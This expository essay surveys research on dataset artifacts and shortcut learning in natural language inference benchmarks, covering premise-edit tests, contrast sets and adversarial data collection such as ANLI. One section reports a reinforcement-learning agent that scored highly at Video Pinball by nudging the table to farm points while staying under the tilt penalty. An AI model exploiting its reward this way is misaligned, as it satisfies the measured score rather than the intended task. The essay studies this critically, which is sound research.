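The most direct test of whether an NLI model uses the premise is to change the premise and keep the hypothesis the same. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences, and a version trained only on hypotheses scored 70%.

They chose the test examples most likely to contain artifacts, which were those that a simple model had labelled correctly. This model was either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a fastText classifier given the words of both sentences. One author then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. The other author labelled the edited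 pairs without seeing the original or intended labels, and the two had substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

They made 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
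| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and got almost all of these edited examples wrong. RoBERTa averaged about 73% accuracy. The fastText classifier got only 16% right, so the edits had not simply introduced new giveaway words.

Srikanth and Rudinger made another 300 edits for a related task, in which a model decides whether a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, this time changing the hypothesis and keeping the new information the same. RoBERTa got about 75% of these right, and fastText got 24%. They concluded that a successful partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is.

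This is good evidence against the strongest charge, that models trained on SNLI read only the hypothesis, but weaker evidence that artifacts had no effect. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was about 18 points below its usual score, although the originals were easy for the simple models. The edited examples may have been harder, but its 42% accuracy on neutral examples that became entailments suggests that the wording of a neutral hypothesis still biased it towards the old label. On the related task, RoBERTa also remained confident in the old label for a small group of examples, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to artifacts.

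These results are also consistent with HANS, because a model can use all of its input and still apply the wrong rule. A model that follows the word overlap rule uses the premise, and its answer can change when the premise changes. The fastText control does not rule out reliance on word overlap, because such a classifier cannot easily check whether the same word appears in both sentences.

### A horse classifier and a pinball player

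Models outside language took shortcuts too, and in some cases researchers could see which part of the input a model was using. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the parts of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. Repeating this for every layer gives each pixel a share of the score, which researchers can plot as a heatmap.

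Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photos. When the classifier recognized a horse, the heatmap was often brightest in the bottom left corner, far from the animal. About a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag there. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the classifier no longer found a horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

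This was hard to detect from the benchmark score. On horses, the classifier scored 80.45 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranked photos with horses above those without. A neural network that used the horse and rider scored only slightly higher, at 81.60, though its lead across all twenty kinds of object was much larger, at 72 to 60. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, although many researchers used the benchmark.

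The network also learned a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edges. In photos of aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth strips of blue sky, which the network learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. People had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups.

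Their other main example is a network trained by reinforcement learning to play the Atari game *Video Pinball*, with the game's score as its reward. It scored higher than human players, but the heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play. It played entirely by "nudging" the table. It first nudged the ball past one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then back and forth over another switch to collect points indefinitely. The game penalizes players who nudge too hard or too often, but the network learned to stay just within the limit.

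Lapuschkin and colleagues ask whether this is cheating. The network's strategy was within the rules of the game and earned the reward used in training, though it was probably not what the game's designers had in mind. Unlike the horse classifier's shortcut, which fails as soon as somebody removes the tag, the pinball strategy would keep earning points in the game the network was trained on until somebody changed that game. On a real pinball machine, the same nudging would probably tilt the table and end the ball.

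## Why did ordinary held-out tests miss the problem?

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's held-out test but failed nearly every HANS example in which word overlap suggested the wrong answer. These results are consistent because a held-out test estimates how well a model will do on more examples from the same source, and HANS came from a different source.

### The same cue in training and testing

Suppose a dataset contains 12,000 sentence pairs, half of them contradictions and half entailments. Its writers used "not" in 40% of the contradictions and 5% of the entailments. A researcher randomly splits the pairs into 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Because the split is random, "not" appears in about 40% of the contradictions and 5% of the entailments in both sets.

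A model trained on these pairs might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", and "entailment" otherwise. This rule is right for the 40% of contradictions that contain the word and the 95% of entailments that do not:

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675

The rule therefore scores 67.5% on the training pairs and within a point or two of that on the test pairs. A model that had only memorized its training pairs would score 100% on those and about 50% on the test, and that drop would reveal the problem, but the rule about "not" produces no drop. Its score would fall to 50% on data where "not" was equally common under both labels, but randomly splitting this dataset will almost never produce such a test set.

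SNLI's test set shares artifacts with its training set. The hypothesis-only network that Poliak and colleagues trained scored 69.2% on SNLI's development set and 69.0% on its test set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailments in either the training or the test set.

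A held-out test can even give the worse of two models the higher score. Suppose Model A understands a random 60% of the pairs in the invented dataset and applies the rule about "not" to the rest. It scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.675, or 87%. Model B understands 70% and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 85%. A developer who goes by the scores would choose Model A, even though it understands fewer of the pairs.

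Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a simple model of biased writing. Suppose "amazing" would fit equally well into positive and negative movie reviews. Whenever a writer thinks of a negative review containing the word, however, they discard the idea with probability *r* and think of another. Among the finished reviews that contain "amazing", the share that are positive is then:

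P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0, half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. If *r* is 0.5, the writers keep every positive idea but only half of the negative ones, so two thirds of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. The formula does not include the number of reviews, so collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the biased share. Hiring more writers helps when their habits differ, since different habits tend to cancel out, but it does not remove habits they share, such as those they all picked up from the same instructions.

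### Equal scores, different models

Held-out tests also don't show which of several possible rules a model has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models with about the same held-out score.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of epidemics, in which infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Here β is the number of people an infected person infects per day, and *D* is the number of days that person is infectious. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, which is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and *D* is 10 and when β is 0.4 and *D* is 5. But each infected person initially infects three others in the first case and two in the second, so the epidemics will peak at different sizes. The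 researchers found settings that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

MultiNLI similarly left BERT free to learn different ways of solving the task. The 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues trained had almost the same MultiNLI scores, but their accuracy on HANS's swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The copies also gave mostly the same answers on MultiNLI. Any two agreed on 93.1% of the development pairs on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815. These results didn't show how differently the copies would do on HANS.

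D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five BERT models they had pretrained separately, training each on MultiNLI 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI's matched set. The rank correlation between these scores and the models' HANS scores was 0.07, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Choosing the model with the best MultiNLI score would have been little better than choosing one at random for getting a good score on HANS.

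If a model can reach the same score without the shortcut, developers can require it to avoid the shortcut without losing accuracy on the benchmark. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this case with what they call structural failures, where the best possible held-out score requires the shortcut. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photo did not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on similar photos.

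NLI seems to have had both problems. Errors on swapped subjects and objects look like underspecification, since some copies of BERT handled these examples much better than others without scoring lower on MultiNLI. Telltale words in the hypothesis are more like the ink, because they help a model with pairs that it cannot otherwise work out, as they helped Model A. Retraining did not always produce a copy that avoided the error, however. HANS also tests whether models recognize that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", and none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies got more than 4% of such examples right.

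### Should any single word predict the label?

It is not obvious which cues should count as artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that had high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with a label, but "amazing" has a high PMI with positive reviews, and few people would call that a flaw in the data.

Gardner and colleagues count the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews as an artifact, at least if the aim is to test whether a model understands language. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, gives any information about the label by itself. Given any one word, each label should then have a probability of 1/2 if there are two labels, or 1/3 with SNLI's three. They set this standard because context, such as negation or sarcasm, can reverse the effect of almost any word. A model that relies on "amazing" has learned how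 reviewers tend to use the word, which helps it sort reviews but doesn't show that it can understand a sentence.

They test each word with a *z*-statistic:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label, and *n* is the number of occurrences. Suppose 40% of a word's occurrences in SNLI are in neutral examples, rather than the expected third. If the word occurs 100 times, *z* is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, *z* is about 14. PMI would be the same in both cases. Some of SNLI's roughly 28,000 different words will look skewed by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5.

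Many words passed the *z* threshold, including common ones with only a slight skew. For neutral, the two words with the highest *z* were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". For entailment, the top word was "there".

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had learned these small skews by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability when shown the high-*z* words than the low-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

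Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing every single-word cue would do both too little and too much. They give a training set of four short reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model could still memorize the four phrases and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but longer phrases raise the same problem. If developers balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each whole text would be equally likely to have either label, so a model could not learn to predict the label from the text.

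Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras, so a reader without further context should assume both, even though either could be false in a particular story. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing a dataset can remove some harmful cues, but doubt that it can remove all of them.

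In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that correlations alone cannot identify the harmful cues. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" are more common in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. "Pizza" is therefore the cue to worry about, since other reviewers may not like pizza, but "amazing" could have just as high a *z*-statistic.

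A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If reviewers used negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" would predict the label by itself, although changing either word could reverse it. Real writing is almost never so evenly balanced. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will be correlated with the label to some degree, even if the annotators are unbiased, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

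I think this is right about the *z*-test, which is better at producing a list of suspects than at convicting them.

Negation in NLI is a hard case because adding "not" to a hypothesis often does change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that affect it but don't determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A good NLI model should therefore use "not" as evidence, but should not infer a contradiction from that word alone. The correlation between negation and contradiction seems to come from the way workers wrote the sentences. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it appears in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

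### What the original test sets could show

Researchers were able to discover the artifacts without new data. Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifiers on the ordinary test sets, and the "easy" and "hard" examples were two parts of those sets. The artifacts had stayed hidden because researchers reported a single accuracy figure for each model and compared it with a majority baseline of about 34%. A score of 86.5% on SNLI looks less impressive beside the 67% that fastText achieved without the premise.

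The same approach would expose Model A. A researcher only has to divide the invented test set according to whether the rule about "not" gives the right answer:

| | Rule right (67.5% of pairs) | Rule wrong (32.5% of pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Simple baselines still reveal flaws in new benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail at a task. In one, τ-bench, replaying the failed runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of cases. The labels for the rest follow a convention that rules based only on a step's position can exploit. Such rules did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed step.

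Existing data have limits, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually find out whether a model uses a cue by testing it on new examples that break the link between the cue and the label. They also have to think of the cue first. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use, because anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have rules that solved the task.

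Even a suspected cue may be hard to test if the original data contain too few exceptions. Only 261 of MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs contradict the word overlap rule. At that rate, the development set would contain about six, far too few to measure how a model handles them, so HANS needed new sentences.

Software can now do some of the searching for artifacts. *UNMASK* gives a language model training examples without their labels and asks it to write suspicious patterns as small true-or-false programs. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The held-out data can show that a pattern is not a fluke, but not whether it is an artifact. Another language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

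On MultiNLI, this confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included word overlap and negation, which nobody had named in advance. But both were well known by 2026, and the language model's training data probably described them, so finding them again is only modest evidence that the method would find a cue no researcher had suspected.

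## How did contrast sets and adversarial data collection expose it?

HANS worked because McCoy and colleagues had guessed which rule BERT was following and could write sentences where that rule fails. Contrast sets and adversarial data collection depend less on a good guess. To build contrast sets, experts edit existing test examples so that the correct answer changes while most of the wording stays the same. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples and find out immediately whether they have fooled a current model.

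### Small edits that change the answer

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, each made up of a test example and small edits of it that usually change the correct label. One of their sets pairs the claim that pupils should wear uniforms at school with the statement that uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. The statement opposes the claim. An editor then changed the claim to say that uniforms should be banned, which the same statement supports. A model that relies on the statement's critical tone will answer "against" both times and get the second one wrong.

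The rule that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" fails in the same way. The hypothesis "The man is not awake" contradicts a premise about a man reading on a train. If an editor changes the premise so that the man is asleep, the hypothesis follows from it. The rule still predicts "contradiction" because the hypothesis still contains "not", so it gets the edited example wrong. The editor does not need to know that "not" is a cue, because changing only the premise leaves every cue in the hypothesis in place.

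Gardner and colleagues define contrast sets in terms of a *decision boundary*, by which they mean the division of all possible inputs according to their correct labels. The *local decision boundary* around a test example *x* is the part of that division close to *x*:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Here *x*′ is another input, *y*′ is its correct label, *d* measures how different two inputs are, and ε is the limit on that difference. A contrast set is a sample from this collection. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so experts judge which edits are small.

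*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every member right. It can reverse the ranking that two models get from test accuracy. In the invented dataset, the "not" rule put Model A ahead of Model B on the held-out test, although A understood only 60% of the pairs and B understood 70%. Suppose a researcher edits every test pair once to reverse its label without adding or removing "not", and each model understands either both versions of a pair or neither. Model A is consistent only on the 60% it understands, because its rule gives the same answer to both versions of every other pair. Model B is consistent on the 70% it understands and, by guessing, on a quarter of the other 30%, for a total of 77.5%.

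### Ten edited test sets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Researchers who knew the datasets well, and in most cases had created them, wrote the edits. They did not check the edits against a model, so that the sets would not be biased towards one model's mistakes. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

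For each dataset, they then tested a model at or near the best performance of the time. These are five of the ten results:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | decide whether a sentence is true of two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ | answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
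| IMDb | decide whether a movie review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | decide whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except that DROP's first two give partial credit. All ten models did worse on the edited examples, by between 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) and 25.7 points (DROP). The consistency figures are hard to compare across datasets because larger sets are harder to get entirely right, and BoolQ has almost five edits per set while IMDb has one.

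The model got 6.2% of the original IMDb reviews wrong and 15.8% of the edited ones. These add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs in which it made a mistake, so it almost never got both versions wrong. Each pair has one positive and one negative review, so getting only one right means giving both the same label. The model did this in nearly every failed pair.

To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, researchers who had not written the edits took the tests for four of the datasets. Their scores barely changed on IMDb (94.3% to 93.9%) and PERSPECTRUM (91.5% to 90.3%), and fell by 3 points on ROPES, a reading comprehension test. On Quoref, where the reader must work out whom or what a word refers to, their scores fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Greater difficulty may therefore explain part of the model's drop on Quoref, but little of its drop on IMDb.

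DROP, which had the largest decline, was not among the four. Its editors deliberately made some questions harder by adding a step of reasoning, but these do not seem to be the main cause of the decline, since the model scored 67.5 on them and only 47.3 on questions where the editors had rearranged events. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually follow the order of the passage. A model that had learned this pattern would do badly when the order changed, even though the reasoning was no harder.

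The most surprising failure was in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Gardner and colleagues tested a parser that scores 95.7% on a standard test of grammar, and it got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. They concluded that it mostly chose by whether "demanded" or "talks" appears more often with "with", and ignored the words that came next. An ordinary test would probably never reveal this, because any given combination, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

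Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can show that a model fails but never that it succeeds. Experts can write only a few of the possible edits to an example, and a model might handle those few with another shortcut. HANS and ordinary tests have the same limitation. Gardner and colleagues also recommend that researchers write contrast sets before releasing a dataset, since people who write them later may already know which mistakes current models make.

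### Training on the edits

Edits that reveal a shortcut might also stop a model from learning it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had already tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. *Counterfactually augmented data* contains both the originals and the revisions.

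Models trained on the original reviews learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to change a movie's genre, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either. A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals and 55.7% on revised reviews, where guessing would give 50%. After training on both kinds, it scored about 82% on originals and 92% on revised reviews. BERT had less room to improve, because it already scored 82.2% on revised reviews after training only on originals.

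For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues had workers make four edits to each of 2,500 SNLI pairs, two to the hypothesis and two to the premise. Each edit changed the label to one of the other two. The table compares BERT models trained on different data.

| BERT's training data | Original SNLI pairs | Pairs with a new premise | Pairs with a new hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
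| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The pairs with a new premise are the strictest test, because the label changes while the hypothesis and its cues stay the same. On these pairs, training on 8,300 examples that included edits worked better than training on 500,000 ordinary ones. The edits also made the hypothesis alone less informative, because the same hypothesis appears with each of the three labels. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary examples and 44.0% after training on the same number of mixed ordinary and edited examples.

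However, these tests contain the same kind of edits as the training data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 NLI pairs (1,700 originals plus their edited versions), on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, a test without such edits, training on the augmented set worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

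One test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the mixture than after training on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found that the mixture contained only about 70% as many different four-word phrases as the ordinary pairs, since an edited sentence repeats most of the original. If the aim is to do well on unfamiliar text, a worker's time may therefore be better spent writing a new example.

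The results for movie reviews were more encouraging. With the same amount of training data, including revised reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Edited training data can therefore improve accuracy on text from other sources, but the NLI results show that it does not always do so. Huang and colleagues still favour such edits for test sets, where repeating most of the original sentence is an advantage.

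### Asking people to fool the model

Editors of contrast sets work without seeing a model's answers. *Adversarial data collection* does the opposite, by asking people to write examples that a current model gets wrong and then checking the labels. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used it to build a dataset known as ANLI. Each round of collection had four steps:

1. A crowd worker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
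2. A model labelled the pair immediately, and the worker saw how probable it considered each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why they thought it had failed. Two other people then checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.
4. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs and older data, and used it in the next round.

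The training data include hypotheses that did not fool the model, but the test sets contain only those confirmed to have fooled it. In one test example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This contradicts the passage, but the model answered "entailment". The word overlap rule would probably have made the same mistake, since most of the hypothesis's words are in the passage.

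Workers had to try harder as the rounds went on:

| Round | Model to fool | Source of the passages | Confirmed model errors, as a share of all hypotheses | Average tries per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

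In the last two rounds, workers faced a copy of RoBERTa chosen at random from several for each turn, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The model's error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.9%, and workers needed 7.4 tries on average.

Nie and colleagues then compared RoBERTa models on the old and new tests. ANLI has equal numbers of each of its three labels, so guessing would score about 33%.

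| RoBERTa's training data | SNLI | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All of ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 92.6% | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 31.1% |
| The same, plus ANLI and a fact-checking dataset | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 53.7% |

A model that scored 92.6% on SNLI scored below chance on ANLI. This sounds worse than it is, because the ANLI tests consist entirely of examples that fooled some model. BERT scored 0% on round 1 because every example there was one it had got wrong. The share of hypotheses that fooled the model is a better guide to how easily people could find its mistakes, though the people who wrote them were trying to fool it.

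RoBERTa's 47.6% accuracy on round 1 is more informative, because the workers in that round were attacking BERT. RoBERTa, a better model trained on the same NLI data, still got about half of their examples wrong, so many of the weaknesses they found were not specific to BERT.

Training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's overall ANLI score from 31.1% to 53.7% without lowering its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues also trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa on the same data, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Reading the premise added 24 points in round 1 but only about 2 points in rounds 2 and 3. ANLI therefore has artifacts of its own. They differ from those in SNLI and MultiNLI, since a hypothesis-only model trained on those two datasets scored about 30% on ANLI, no better than guessing.

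Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap in the later rounds to the examples being so hard that even a model given the premise did little better than one guessing from the hypothesis alone. Under either explanation, much of the improvement in those rounds may not have come from better inference. Their results on other challenge sets are clearer. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but made almost no difference on tests of misleading negation and word overlap.

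### Does the test measure ability or one model's weaknesses?

Bowman helped create both SNLI and MultiNLI. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), he and Dahl agree that standard benchmarks are broken but reject adversarial test sets as the solution, partly because such tests can favour models that are different without being better.

Suppose a current model gets 100 of 1,000 candidate examples wrong, and those 100 become the test, so the model scores 0% on it. A second model also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 10 of those are in the test. It scores 90%, although the two models are equally accurate on the full 1,000.

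ANLI shows some sign of this. Nie and colleagues also trained XLNet, a model of a different design, on all the same data. RoBERTa scored higher on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on round 1 (73.8% to 67.6%). But XLNet scored higher on round 2 (50.7% to 48.9%) and round 3 (48.3% to 44.4%), the rounds in which workers had been trying to fool RoBERTa.

Bowman and Dahl also object that anything the current model already does well will disappear from the test, even if it is an essential part of the task. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) gives some idea of how much the content can shift. An expert spent several hundred hours labelling the kinds of reasoning in ANLI's 3,200 development examples. Reasoning about numbers mattered in 40.8% of those from round 1, 38.5% from round 2 and 20.3% from round 3.

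The decline in numerical examples could be good news if workers wrote fewer of them because the models had learned to handle numbers. RoBERTa's improvement on numerical reasoning supports that explanation. But the large drop came in round 3, when the passages also became more varied, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a model that lost the ability to reason about numbers would lose less accuracy on round 3 than on round 1. The expert disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels, so labelling mistakes were not the main source of the dataset's difficulty.

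In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these worries on a larger scale by filtering existing test sets, which is much cheaper than hiring people to write new examples. They used one model, the adversary, to encode each example, then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the encoded training data and removed the test examples that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this with 18 adversaries on four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI.

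Filtering with a stronger adversary produced a harder test. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining examples. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, and filtering lowered a model's score most when the adversary had started from the same pretrained network. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias against the adversary in ANLI, but they had too few human-written sets to draw firm conclusions.

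They point out that some instability is inevitable, because if all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change their order. But whatever its cause, the instability makes a heavily filtered test a poor way to choose between models.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary benchmarks by improving how people write and check the examples. They mention paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words, and they single out contrast sets as a promising way for experts to correct artifacts. They also see a use for adversarial competitions that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems. Attackers target each system separately, so no system does better merely because it differs from the one the examples were written to fool.

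### Does training on adversarial examples help?

A biased test might still make good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the groups saw the same Wikipedia passages. Workers facing a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so five successes on a passage would double their pay.

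The researchers then trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary ones. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial tests that other researchers had collected. On one of these tests, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But models trained on ordinary questions usually did better on 12 other datasets, most of which were not adversarial. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of the 12.

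On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, for example, BERT answered 35.1% of questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 30.3% after training on a random selection of questions that workers wrote to try to fool it, and 23.5% after training only on those that did fool it. Trying to fool the model therefore made the questions less useful as training data for BioASQ, and keeping only the successful ones made them less useful still.

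One reason may be that the workers avoided the kinds of questions that BERT answered well. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Bowman and Dahl had warned about this loss of easy questions, but here it affected the training data. Another possible reason is that some questions counted as fooling BERT only because the worker's own answer was wrong, since other people checked only about a fifth of the questions. Mixing the adversarial questions with older, ordinary data reduced the disadvantage but did not always remove it.

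The experiment covered only one round, against fixed models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested much longer collection. Workers in three separate groups wrote NLI hypotheses about just ten passages over 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and other workers checked all of them.

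For the test, NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 further hypotheses on the same passages without using a model. After four rounds, the ordinary data had produced the most accurate model, but by the end the data from the group facing the retrained model were the best. A model trained on them scored 84.4%, making 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that buying fewer of them was still better value.

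The adversarial examples were more varied and had weaker artifacts. On this two-label task, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the data from the group facing the retrained model. ALBERT, a model of another design, reached 85.8% when trained on the adversarial data and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data, so the benefit went beyond fixing weaknesses specific to RoBERTa.

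The two experiments are compatible because a worker trying to fool a fixed model can keep returning to the same few weaknesses, while a model that learns from its mistakes forces the worker to look for new ones. But Wallace and colleagues measured the benefit on the same ten passages that the workers had written about for 20 rounds. On HANS and on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the RoBERTa model they had started from.

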